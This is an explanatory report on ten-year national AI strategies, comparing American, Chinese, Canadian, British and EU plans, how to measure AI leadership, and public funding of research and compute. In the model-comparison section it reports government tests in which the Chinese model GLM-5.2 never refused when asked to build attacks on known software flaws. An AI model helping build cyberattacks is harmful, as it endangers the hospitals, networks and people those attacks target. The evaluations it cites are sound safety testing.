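# Ten-Year National AI Strategies: Economic Leadership, Security and the Trade-offs Between Them

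## What a ten-year national AI strategy contains

A national AI strategy is a public document that sets out a government's plans for artificial intelligence over several years. It covers which research and equipment the government will fund, how it will encourage firms and public services to use AI, which parts of the supply chain it wants to control, and how it will handle the dangers. Governments usually give two reasons for writing one. They expect AI to make the country richer and to change who can threaten whom. The first reason, called economic leadership, has three separate parts: producing AI, selling it abroad, and raising productivity by using it. The second, security, covers the armed forces, essential networks and power systems, and the safety of AI systems themselves.

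The two reasons often conflict. A government that lets its firms rely on foreign chips and cloud services gets computing power sooner, but that supply is easier to cut off.

### Who writes the strategy and what force it has

The executive branch normally writes the strategy, often after a public consultation. In the United States, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, David Sacks, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy developed the AI Action Plan of July 2025, according to Good Morning America's *Trump administration's new artificial intelligence plan focuses on deregulation, beating China* (2025). They could draw on more than 10,000 public comments. Canada's government received more than 11,000 submissions for its 2026 strategy and appointed a task force of 28 experts. China's five-year plans involve more bodies. The Communist Party's Central Committee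 makes recommendations, the State Council (the cabinet) drafts the plan, and the National People's Congress approves it, according to Xinhua's *China adopts law on national development planning* (2026).

The legal force of these documents varies a good deal, and the American plan has very little. Rubin, Damle and colleagues (2025), lawyers at Latham & Watkins, point out that it does not formally bind anyone, so federal agencies may consider its recommended actions and companies may ignore them. The binding parts are in three executive orders that the president issued alongside it. As Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025) explains, one order restricts which language models federal agencies may buy, another speeds up the approval of data centres, and the third creates a programme for exporting American AI.

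The plan also came with little money. Steidler, in *Five Things to Know from Today's White House AI Action Plan*, found no call for large federal appropriations, which leaves agencies to pay for the work from budgets that may be shrinking. In Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan* (2025), Raj Korpan gives the example of the National Science Foundation, which the White House assigned a long list of AI tasks while the administration was cancelling more than 1,600 of its research grants.

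China's plans carry more weight, and a National Development Planning Law has backed them since 12 March 2026. The law requires goals, indicators, and mid-term and final evaluations. According to China Policy's *Two Sessions* (2026), its main purpose is to end the discretion of ministries and local governments to adjust plans along the way. The closing chapter of the current plan, translated in EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan*, separates binding indicators from indicative ones. The government assigns particular bodies responsibility for binding indicators, such as those on public services or the environment. For indicative ones, which include industrial development, it undertakes only to create favourable conditions. Most AI goals are industrial, so they are probably indicative. The same chapter gives the plan's major tasks priority in central spending, but the chapters on computing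 power and AI specify no amounts.

An AI law creates duties that a court or regulator can enforce, whereas a strategy can only promise legislation. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, companies that sell certain kinds of AI system have to meet set requirements or risk a fine. Canada's strategy promises new rules on privacy and online safety, which Parliament still has to pass. A national strategy is also broader than a defence strategy, and governments disagree about how far the two should overlap. Britain published a separate Defence AI Strategy in 2022, some months after its civilian one. The White House put military adoption into its general plan, and China's five-year outline has chapters on the armed forces, data markets and care for the elderly.

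### The AI stack

Policy documents often describe AI as a stack of layers, each of which depends on the ones below it. The layers listed vary slightly, but most documents include energy, chips, data centres, models and applications. A country can be strong in one layer and weak in another.

**Energy** underlies the rest of the strategy because AI needs a large, steady supply of electricity. The White House says American generating capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has built out its grid. Canada has clean power but little to spare for big new sites, and its government expects it will need to double the country's electricity infrastructure by 2050.

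**Chips** come next. AI runs on specialised processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which supply the processing power known as compute. Very few countries can make advanced chips. The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the American plan as recorded in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, says the United States and its close allies have near-monopolies on many critical parts of the manufacturing process. This is why export controls, which are legal restrictions on supplying goods or services to foreign countries, concentrate on chips.

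**Data centres** house the chips, cool them and connect them to users, who often rent the compute through a cloud service. Planners measure the centres by the power they draw. The Government of Canada's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* cites an estimate that commercial users in Canada will need 5.5 gigawatts of AI compute by 2030. The government is now finalising partnerships for domestically controlled capacity, which have proposed 0.85 gigawatts by that date, about 15 per cent of the estimate. Foreign-owned operators would presumably supply much of the rest.

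**Models** are the systems that perform AI tasks. Developers train a model by running enormous amounts of data through it, and what it learns is stored as a very long list of numbers called the model weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough compute can run the model, so a thief who copies them has taken most of what the developer paid for. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability of its time. By late 2026 the best frontier models could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and had helped to settle famous open problems in mathematics. Some developers publish their weights. People can then adapt and run these open-weight models without the developer's consent, and the developer can no longer withdraw them.

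**Applications** are the products that people use. One Canadian example is CHARTWatch, a system at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto that monitors patients' data and warns staff hours before a patient deteriorates. After the hospital started using it, unexpected deaths on the ward fell by 26 per cent. Most of the gains in productivity and public services that governments hope for come from applications, though the layers underneath get more attention.

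A country can assess its independence separately for each layer of the stack. It has sovereign capability in a layer if it could keep using and governing that layer after a foreign government or firm withdrew access to it. Canadian officials assessed each layer this way and found a Canadian presence in all of them but serious dependence in several, above all in cloud services and GPU manufacturing.

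### How the form developed

China's State Council set the pattern for national AI strategies in July 2017 with its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, four months after Canada's budget funded a national programme of AI research institutes. The Chinese plan, translated in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), has three steps. By 2020 China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries and have a core AI industry worth more than 150 billion yuan. By 2025 it was to lead the world in some technologies, with a core industry worth more than 400 billion yuan. By 2030 it was to be the world's primary centre of AI innovation, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan and related industries worth more than 10 trillion.

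The plan also included many of the mechanisms that later strategies copied or developed independently. It gave the Ministry of Science and Technology an office to carry out the plan, set up an advisory committee, and provided for annual and interim assessments. Public money was to come largely from existing programmes, and companies and investors were to supply the rest of the funding. Security featured throughout the plan, and a section on "military-civilian integration" called for civilian laboratories and the defence industry to share AI research with each other.

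The American counterpart came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018 under the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Half of its final report, delivered in March 2021, dealt with defending the country and half with winning the technology competition. The commissioners recommended that the armed forces and intelligence agencies be ready for AI by 2025, and that non-defence research funding double each year until it reached $32 billion. Congress and the president were free to ignore these recommendations.

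Britain's National AI Strategy of September 2021 was the first of these strategies explicitly presented as a ten-year plan. It had three pillars: investing in the long-term needs of AI research and business, spreading the benefits across sectors and regions, and governing the technology. But ministers sorted its key actions into those due within three months, six months, and a year or more. This combination of a long horizon and a short-term list of actions has recurred since.

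### The current strategies side by side

| Country and documents | Aim | Horizon | Main instruments | Treatment of security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United States:** AI Action Plan (July 2025) | Global dominance in AI | No dated targets; action expected within a year | Deregulation, faster permits, exports of American AI | Export controls, military adoption, tests of frontier models |
| **China:** AI Plus (August 2025), 15th Five-Year Plan (March 2026) | AI throughout the economy; technological self-reliance | Steps for 2027, 2030 and 2035 | National computing network, sector programmes, state finance and purchasing | Domestic hardware and software, risk monitoring; separate chapters on defence |
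| **Canada:** AI for All (June 2026) | Trust, opportunity and sovereignty | Main targets for 2031 and 2034 | Public supercomputer, finance for firms, training, alliances | Public safety and independence from foreign suppliers; defence mostly elsewhere |
| **United Kingdom:** AI Opportunities Action Plan (January 2025), Treasury package (October 2026) | Growth, with more British-made AI | Public compute to 2030; newer sums tied to the budget | Data-centre zones, public compute, state investment in firms | Model testing, cyber defence, biosecurity |
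| **European Union:** AI Continent Action Plan (April 2025), Apply AI Strategy (October 2025) | Industrial use of AI and less dependence on others | Five to seven years for data-centre capacity | Shared computing centres, sector programmes | AI Act for product safety; national security stays with member states |

Unlike the other strategies, the American one is hardly a long-term plan. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* sets the goal of "global dominance in artificial intelligence" in its introduction, but then lists tasks, many with a lead agency and none with a target date in the 2030s. The White House counted more than 90 actions and said it would take them "in the coming weeks and months", the trade outlet MeriTalk reported; Akin Gump counted over 100 and reported that officials expected a timeline of six to twelve months. A practical reason for the short timeline is that a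 president has a four-year term and cannot commit a successor. President Trump had himself revoked the previous administration's main AI order. Still, several items, such as power stations, chip factories and a standing alliance of countries that buy American AI, would take most of a decade to produce results, so their success depends on later governments that have not committed to them.

China's targets extend further, to 2035. In the AI Plus policy, the State Council (2025) named six fields for AI to enter: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation. The policy sets numerical targets for the adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and 2030. The 2035 target has no figure and says only that China is to have "fully entered" a new stage of intelligent economy and society. It is hard to see how an evaluator could show that China had missed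 it. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state's main planning body, coordinates the work, and individual sectors have more detailed plans. The manufacturing plan, in CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, includes the selection of 1,000 model enterprises.

The Five-Year Plan then placed AI near the centre of economic policy. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), counted 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the 2021 plan. Chorzempa also found the Chinese and American plans more alike than their reputations suggest, since both treat AI as a matter of strategic competition, aim to speed it up, and favour open models despite the risks. The largest difference is in the role of the state. The US government mostly wants to remove obstacles for private firms, while the Chinese government wants to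 organise the supply of chips, computing power and data so that none of it depends on the United States. Ben Murphy, a translator of Chinese policy at Georgetown University, adds in the same forum that the plan contains many aspirations but few specifics.

Of the five, Canada's strategy comes closest to an ordinary ten-year plan, with dates and sums in the same document. The government wants 60 per cent of businesses to use AI by 2034 and a world-class public supercomputer by 2031. It has set aside C$700 million to give smaller firms affordable compute and C$500 million for a fund that can take stakes in AI companies. Its "build-partner-buy" rule for infrastructure is to build key capabilities at home where possible, and otherwise to work with trusted allies or buy on the market. Ministers admit that AI is moving faster than any strategy can anticipate and promise to keep the plan under review,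 but they name no date for a review and no independent body to conduct it.

British policy has moved towards security in the five years since the ten-year strategy. The AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, which the investor Matt Clifford wrote for the government, was chiefly about growth, and its best-known proposal was a twentyfold increase in public AI compute by 2030. The package in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) includes £415 million for security: £165 million for biosecurity, £120 million for the AI Security Institute, which tests new models, £70 million for a centre that looks for weaknesses in critical systems, and £60 million for cyber defence. The Treasury argues that growth depends on this spending, because firms will not invest in or adopt AI if their systems are open to attack.

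This kind of planning is awkward for the European Union because the treaties leave national security to the member states. The Commission can fund shared computing centres and write rules for the single market, so its two 2025 plans deal mainly with computing capacity and industrial use. A European strategy that combined economic and military aims would need the agreement of governments that do not all see the same threats.

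### The decisions a strategy has to make

These governments differ, but they face much the same decisions, and the early decisions narrow the later ones. A government first has to define success and assess where the country stands now, because one that hopes to sell frontier models needs different things from one that mainly wants its hospitals and small firms to use them. It can then decide how much research and computing power to pay for, and how to get businesses and public services to use AI.

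Wider use of AI makes dependence on foreign suppliers riskier, so a government must next decide what to build at home, what to buy abroad and what to withhold from rivals. It must then decide which tasks the armed forces should give to AI, and how to protect power grids, networks and the models themselves from attack and theft. Rivals watch these choices and respond, so the government also has to judge when pursuing a lead makes the country less safe, and how it could keep a lead, alone or by agreement, without intensifying a race. Finally, it must decide how to divide the money among these purposes and when to review the division.

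## Setting the goals and measuring the starting position

A goal is testable if it has a measure, a current value, a target value and a date, and if someone outside the responsible ministry can check the result. Canada's target of having 60 per cent of businesses use AI by 2034 meets this standard, provided the government defines what counts as use. The American aim of global dominance is not testable because the White House did not specify what kind of lead it wanted, over whom, or by how much.

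"Leadership" and "security" are too broad to measure. Each covers at least three goals, and a country can gain on one while losing on another.

| Goal | Possible measure | Who can supply it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Produce frontier AI** | Months between the best domestic model and the world's best | Independent test centres | The answer depends heavily on the choice of tests |
| **Sell AI abroad** | Revenue from foreign customers | Company accounts, trade statistics | Free models earn nothing, however many people use them |
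| **Raise productivity by using AI** | Output per hour in sectors that use AI heavily, against those that do not | National statistics office | Gains appear slowly and may have other causes |
| **Military advantage** | Results of exercises with AI and without it | Defence ministry | Mostly secret, and the real opponent is absent |
| **Resilience to attack** | How far a hired team of attackers gets, and how long services take to recover | National cyber agency | Covers only the attacks that planners thought of |
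| **Freedom from foreign coercion** | How long essential services keep running after a supplier withdraws | Regulators and operators | Real tests are disruptive, so officials tend to rely on estimates |

### What the measures capture

Sales and use can give opposite impressions of a country's position in AI. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 per cent of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of findings from the research institute Epoch AI. Yet *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, reports that a Chinese model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, was the most used on OpenRouter in the month to early October. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, covers only part of the market, and cheap models can attract heavy use without earning much. A government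 should track revenue if it wants export income, and use if it wants foreign developers to build on its technology.

Productivity is probably the goal that matters most to citizens, and it is the slowest to show results. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, an annual statistical survey, reports productivity gains of 14 to 50 per cent, according to Caixin Global (2026). Those figures presumably describe particular kinds of work, and gains of that size are unlikely to appear in the national accounts soon. *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), an essay from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, points out that electricity took decades to produce measurable gains. A ten-year plan could therefore end before productivity, its main measure, rises. Planners need AI adoption figures in the meantime, but should treat them as an early sign rather than the result.

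Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, propose measuring military strength with a method adapted from comparisons of air forces. They would count the computing power a country can use to run AI and the frontier models it can field, in both the newest and earlier generations. This is practical because outsiders can estimate both. However, the count measures only potential, and an army that has the models but has not changed how it plans or trains may gain very little from them.

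Defenders of power grids and banks also need to know how much warning they will get. Britain's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two Chinese open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. This is roughly how long it takes a hacking ability to spread from a model that a company controls to one that anyone can download. Operators could use the gap to set deadlines for repairing weak points. But it measures the threat, and exercises are still the only way to find out whether defences are improving.

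Clancy and Naugle measure a country's independence by the share of its compute, and of its frontier models, that comes from domestic sources, with each share running from 0 to 1. A country can score high and still depend on a foreign supplier further down the stack. According to Stanford HAI (2026), the institute behind the AI Index, the United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, but a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. American compute would score close to 1 despite this dependence on Taiwan. A better test is to cut off a supplier for a day in a controlled drill and record what stops working.

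### Being ahead and being better off

A country's goals can be relative, measured against a rival, or absolute, measured against its own past. Military advantage is a relative goal. Productivity and resilience are absolute goals, since a Canadian hospital gains nothing when a Chinese hospital's software gets worse. Producing frontier models can be either, depending on whether the government wants good models or models better than a rival's.

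The same policy can advance one kind of goal and set back the other. Suppose AI adds $100 billion a year to country A's economy and $80 billion to country B's. If A sells B its best chips, the figures might rise to $120 billion and $115 billion. A would be $20 billion a year richer, but its lead would shrink from $20 billion to $5 billion. If A bans the sales, the figures might be $95 billion and $60 billion. A's lead would grow to $35 billion, but A would be $5 billion a year poorer.

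The United States faces this choice over the H200, an advanced Nvidia chip. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that exporting three million of them to China in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. The sales would seriously weaken the American lead but bring in export income. A ban would protect the lead and give up that income, but it would also help Huawei. Epoch AI reports that after Nvidia paused its official exports, Huawei became the largest source of AI computing power in China, at least by the chips' rated performance. That help looks small so far, as Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

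Whether a lead is worth pursuing depends on what the government wants it for, and a rival may want something else. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to use and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean AI that matches people across all mental work. If Chan is right, the United States could reach general intelligence first while China equipped its factories with AI, and each could report that it was ahead. Relative goals are also risky. Clancy and Naugle warn that arms races may follow once governments base decisions on a rival's relative AI power. A strategy should therefore give a reason for every relative goal and make the rest of its goals absolute.

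### Where the United States and China stand

**Compute.** Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that, since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China makes. Stanford HAI puts the world total at the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. Capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year, so estimates of national shares can go out of date quickly.

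These shares need some correction before they are used to set goals. Epoch AI derives them from customs records, which may miss smuggled chips. Its middle estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Chinese customers can also rent computing power in foreign data centres, generally legally, which the smuggling estimate excludes. The US government does not control most of the chips in the American share. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also finds that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to the leading model developers, so a national total is only a rough guide to who can train the best model.

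**Models.** On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has tested newer Chinese models using a method from school examinations. Each model has a capability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). A model whose capability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, then compares each Chinese model's release date with that of the American model closest to it in capability.

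In April 2026 CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, on nine benchmarks in cyber security, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek's own results had put it level with American models only two months old. The results differed because the model did worse on several tests that DeepSeek had not reported, including some whose questions are not public. But it cost less to run than the closest American equivalent on five of the seven benchmarks that CAISI could compare.

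GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June, came closer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found its overall capabilities similar to those of a six-month-old American model, and its cyber capabilities similar to those of a four-month-old one. The assessment also found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber questions, but never refused when assigned to build attacks against known software flaws.

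The scores, in per cent, show how much the gap depends on the test:

| Test | GPT-5.5 (US) | GLM-5.2 (China) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (China) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced school mathematics (SMT 2025) | 99 | 98 | 96 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| Hacking challenges (CTF Archive Diamond) | 71 | 39 | 32 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 78 | 42 | 44 |

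All three models score close to full marks in mathematics, so that test barely distinguishes them. PortBench is harder, and developers cannot have trained their models on its questions because CAISI has never published them.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, has been only partly evaluated. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered only hacking. One test used 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The strongest models managed to run arbitrary code in 20 of the 41 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. Another test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The assessment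 gave no overall lag in months, so Kimi K3 cannot be added to the series.

CAISI, now renamed CAISSI, is not neutral. Its duties, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, include helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. But it committed to its tests before it saw DeepSeek's results, and Epoch AI found a similar average gap using a different method.

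Some other figures suggest almost no gap. The AI Index had the best American model 2.7 per cent ahead in March 2026, and Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research service, put the difference at around 3 per cent in the autumn, China Daily reported. The gap was much wider on another index by December, when the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave the best American model 65 points and the best Chinese one 47. The Chinese AI entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (2026) cites these scores in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"). Percentages from different tests are not comparable, which is a good reason to measure the gap in months.

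Measuring the gap in months is also difficult, because companies release models at irregular intervals and two models rarely score the same. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 explains that an analyst can date the lag from the American model scoring just above the Chinese one, the one scoring just below it, or trend lines through both countries' results. The first two methods overstate or understate the gap, so the blogger prefers trend lines. Chinese models appear to have been six to eight months behind on broad tests in the first half of 2026. The gap may have widened since, but Artificial Analysis changed its tests in late October, so its new scores cannot show whether it has.

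**Investment and talent.** Caixin Global reports that, according to the 2026 AI Index, American private investment in AI came to $285.9 billion and American organisations produced 50 notable models to China's 30. Private investment is a poor basis for comparison with China, where the state pays for more of the work. Talent is even harder to measure. In the same index, China leads in publications and has 41 per cent of top papers, but counting papers leaves out research that companies don't publish. A strategy would do better to count how many AI specialists the country trains, how many it attracts and how many are still there five years later. Clancy and Naugle treat the supply of skilled staff as one of the limits on growth, because training more is slow and expensive.

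### Goals for a middle power

If the United States and China have about 82 per cent of the world's AI compute, all other countries share the remaining 18 per cent or so. Getting ahead of the leaders at the frontier within the decade is not a realistic goal for Canada or Britain, and a strategy that adopts it will waste money.

The Bennett School essay goes further and argues that the race metaphor harms such countries. Frontier AI companies do compete for market share, but it is misleading to describe nations as being in the same contest. The metaphor makes a government's interest in AI look like a choice of sides. On this view, a middle power needs to know in detail where it sits in international supply chains, since about two-thirds of trade in manufactured items consists of components and no country makes everything itself. It should find its weak points with industry's help, support open-source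 models, use public purchasing to build domestic suppliers, and enforce competition law so that it does not depend on a few dominant firms. Vietnam, one of the essay's examples, combines a national technology company and research on local-language models with foreign partnerships.

There is still a serious case for choosing a side, because a country that keeps its distance from both powers may end up with weaker tools and less warning of threats. Independence in every layer is enormously expensive, and the leader's models are better. Open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. An ally may also get help that it could not buy. Britain's institute tested Kimi K3, a new foreign model, jointly with its American counterpart and learned about the model's hacking abilities within a week of its release.

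But a leader can withdraw what it supplies, or threaten to, which weakens that case. The Bennett School essay accuses Washington of already using its control of key infrastructure to punish those who fall out of line. This risk matters more for some uses than others. Most hospitals and small firms would lose little by running an open-weight model four months behind the best, and they could keep using it whatever the leader did. A cyber defence agency facing attackers with the newest models has much more to lose from a delay. It seems sensible for a middle power to align closely with a leader where it needs frontier models and keep a tested alternative elsewhere.

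Its goals then differ from those of the United States. It might aim to raise output per hour in three or four named sectors by a set amount, to keep payments and emergency services running for 30 days if it loses any one foreign supplier, and to become hard to replace in one part of the supply chain. It can achieve all of these through its own efforts, without overtaking another country.

### Common errors

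Governments like a single rank because it is easy to quote in a speech. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the highest-placed Chinese model on Artificial Analysis's list, ranked twelfth in December 2026. It had ranked fourth in the world under the previous version of the tests. The new version has more real software engineering, research tasks and unpublished questions, and Qi thinks it is a better guide to what models can do. New American releases may explain part of the fall. Either way, a minister who had promised a place in the top five would have missed the target even though nothing had gone wrong in the country's own industry. Governments can avoid this by using a small set of measures, fixing the tests in advance and re-running old models whenever the tests change.

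Targets for inputs can also mislead. Britain's plan for a twentyfold increase in public AI compute sets no goal for what researchers or public services should achieve with it. The Bennett School essay quotes Cambridge colleagues who complain that British innovation policy pays for compute and research without securing commitments from institutions to adopt the results. China has a similar problem. In an interview reported by China Daily, Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a state telecommunications research academy, said that the country had built large amounts of computing capacity but that its domestic chips often use different software, so developers lose time adapting their models. Each input target needs a matching measure of outcomes, such as how many research groups used the machines and what they produced.

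Finally, some goals have no funding, like the AI tasks that the White House assigned to the National Science Foundation. A finance ministry can catch this before publication by making a table with goals as rows and budget lines as columns, then marking which line pays for which goal. If a row is empty, ministers should either fund the goal or drop it.

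## Funding research and computing power

Private companies spend far more on AI than governments do. Investors plan to put more than $100 billion into one data-centre campus in Paducah, Kentucky, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). The department, which owns the site, asked Congress for $1.2 billion for 2027 to fund a new AI and quantum office. Both chambers rejected the request, according to Wilkinson's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (2026). Governments cannot match private spending and have little reason to try, because public money does more good when spent on things the country needs but companies have little incentive to buy.

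### What companies leave undone

The case for public funding is clearest in basic research, because a company that pays for it cannot keep most of the benefit when rivals can read the results too. *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, a paper from the Washington think tank IFP, gives the example of the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of protein structures started by Brookhaven National Laboratory. Decades later, Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold, its Nobel Prize-winning model, on the data. A company would hardly have paid for the collection in the 1970s, when nobody could foresee that use.

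Companies now lead in building AI models, so a government that funds another general-purpose language model will probably duplicate their work. This lends some support to the usual objection that public money displaces private money. IFP advises the Department of Energy to ask what any new model would add, and to concentrate on scientific data, basic science and classified research.

Spending on computers can also displace the research they are meant to serve. For 2027 the White House proposed cutting the budget of the Department of Energy's Office of Science by $1.1 billion, or 13 per cent, to $7.14 billion (Zhang, 2026, *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research*). The cut is almost as large as the $1.2 billion the White House wanted for supercomputers. A year earlier it had asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main funder of university computer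 science, by 57 per cent (Congressional Research Service, *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*). Congress cut it by 3 per cent (Congressional Research Service, *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding*), but university researchers could not have planned a five-year project while the larger cut was pending.

Universities and small firms need shared compute because they have trouble borrowing to buy their own. A university cannot borrow against a discovery it may never sell, and a lender cannot easily judge a start-up with no revenue. Larger buyers are crowding out smaller Canadian start-ups, according to *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government's 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge* (Nichols, 2026). But when chips are scarce, a subsidy may just raise their price, or go to firms that would have bought the compute anyway.

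Companies also underinvest in safety research. If a model helps someone attack a hospital, most of the harm falls on the hospital and its patients, and a developer that finds a way to prevent such attacks also helps its competitors. Public money is unlikely to displace much private safety research, because outsiders have good reason to doubt a developer's tests of its own product. The practical difficulty is giving public researchers access to the newest models and enough compute to study them, so a grant for safety research should include both.

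The case for secure government compute is simpler, because the government is the customer. Nuclear laboratories and intelligence agencies hold data that they cannot put on an ordinary cloud service. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) reports that the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear weapons, has launched its first cloud for secret nuclear data but publishes no figures on its use. Agencies should still rent commercial capacity for most of their work, which is not secret.

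A company that pays to train researchers can lose them to a rival the following year, so governments pay for much of the training. But the graduates may then leave the country. The Government of Canada plans to increase its CIFAR AI Chairs, which fund leading researchers, from 130 to nearly 200. It is pairing this with faster immigration for AI specialists, and has a separate C$1.7 billion plan to attract talent. *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy announced $96 million for early-career researchers and a new graduate fellowship in October.

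Transmission lines pose a coordination problem, because a new line can serve many customers but the first data centre to need it has no reason to pay for those that arrive later. Canada's federal government is putting C$10 billion behind a C$70 billion programme of hydroelectric dams and transmission lines in Labrador, according to Digital Journal's *Canada puts $10B behind landmark $70B electricity build* (2026). The objection that public money displaces private spending is stronger here than for research, since the largest AI companies can afford their own power stations. It seems fair for the public to share the cost of lines that everyone will use, and for developers to pay for their own generation and connections.

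Public money can also arrive too late. Canada announced its Compute Access Fund, which subsidises computing power for small firms, in December 2024 and made the first awards in May 2026. At the growth rate in Stanford's AI Index, the world's AI computing capacity would have grown more than fivefold in those 17 months. A small firm could easily have failed or moved abroad while it waited. Rolling applications decided within weeks would suit such support better than one large annual round.

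### How the main programmes compare

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which began as a pilot in January 2024, gives researchers and students access to computing power, data and models. NSF, which runs it, says it has supported more than 600 research projects and 6,000 students, with resources from 13 other federal agencies and 28 outside partners. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) gives a wider count of about 900 research teams and educators reached in two and a half years.

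NAIRR is cheap because its partners supply most of its resources. NSF has awarded $35 million over five years for an operations centre, which will run a single portal, train users and coordinate suppliers. That sum would buy only about 700 accelerators, or specialised AI chips, at the price assumed in the example below. The programme has clearly widened access, though the number of teams is a poor measure of what they discovered. It also depends on its partners' continued support, and a company that donates chip time can stop when its own customers want it.

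The Genesis Mission is much larger. President Trump launched it in November 2025 to use AI to double the productivity of American science within a decade. The Department of Energy is building a shared platform of supercomputers, data and models, and teams from laboratories, universities and companies compete for awards. The department had chosen 297 projects by October (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards*, Department of Energy, 2026).

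The Genesis Mission's budget is harder to determine. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) counts commitments from more than 15 agencies, including data and research facilities as well as awards. IFP found that most of the Energy Department's early funding for the mission came from its regular budget. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, describes a $293 million funding round as money taken from other offices' research budgets, which those offices then had to compete to win back. Darío Gil, who leads the mission, disputes reports that research funds are being diverted to it, according to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026). A government could settle such disputes by reporting new and reassigned money separately.

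Gil calls Genesis "a decade-long endeavor", but Congress funds it one year at a time. A Senate draft would allow about $468 million for Genesis work in 2027. The department is operating on a temporary budget that expires on 11 December. Companies have pledged $2.5 billion in compute, access to models and other support, over five times the Senate figure. IFP objects to the mission's 26 challenges and wants the department to choose a handful with measurable outcomes.

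Data centres on federal sites need less public money because the government mainly contributes land. The Department of Energy listed 16 possible sites in April 2025. At Paducah, a former uranium plant, it chose the investment firm Brookfield to develop a 1.8-gigawatt campus. At Savannah River in South Carolina, it has chosen a contractor to negotiate a lease for a 1-gigawatt data centre, but NNSA (2026) says this is not a final award. Pounds reports in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that the department is not accepting the private proposals it had invited for the Tennessee site. These sites may eventually add a lot of computing capacity, but most of it will belong to private developers, and none of the arrangements announced so far reserves computing time for universities.

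Canada funds computing power more directly. It divided C$2 billion from its 2024 budget among compute for small firms, commercial data centres and public supercomputing (Government of Canada, 2025). The supercomputer programme may provide up to about C$890 million over seven fiscal years from 2026–27 for design, construction and operation, according to the *Program guide* from ISED, the industry department. Bidders must show how they would deliver significant service within 18 months of selection, BetaKit's *Canada opens applications to build a public AI supercomputer* reports. Canada also agreed in October to join the European supercomputer programme, according to *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities* (McLauchlan, 2026). This might give its researchers access to a supercomputer sooner than a domestic machine would.

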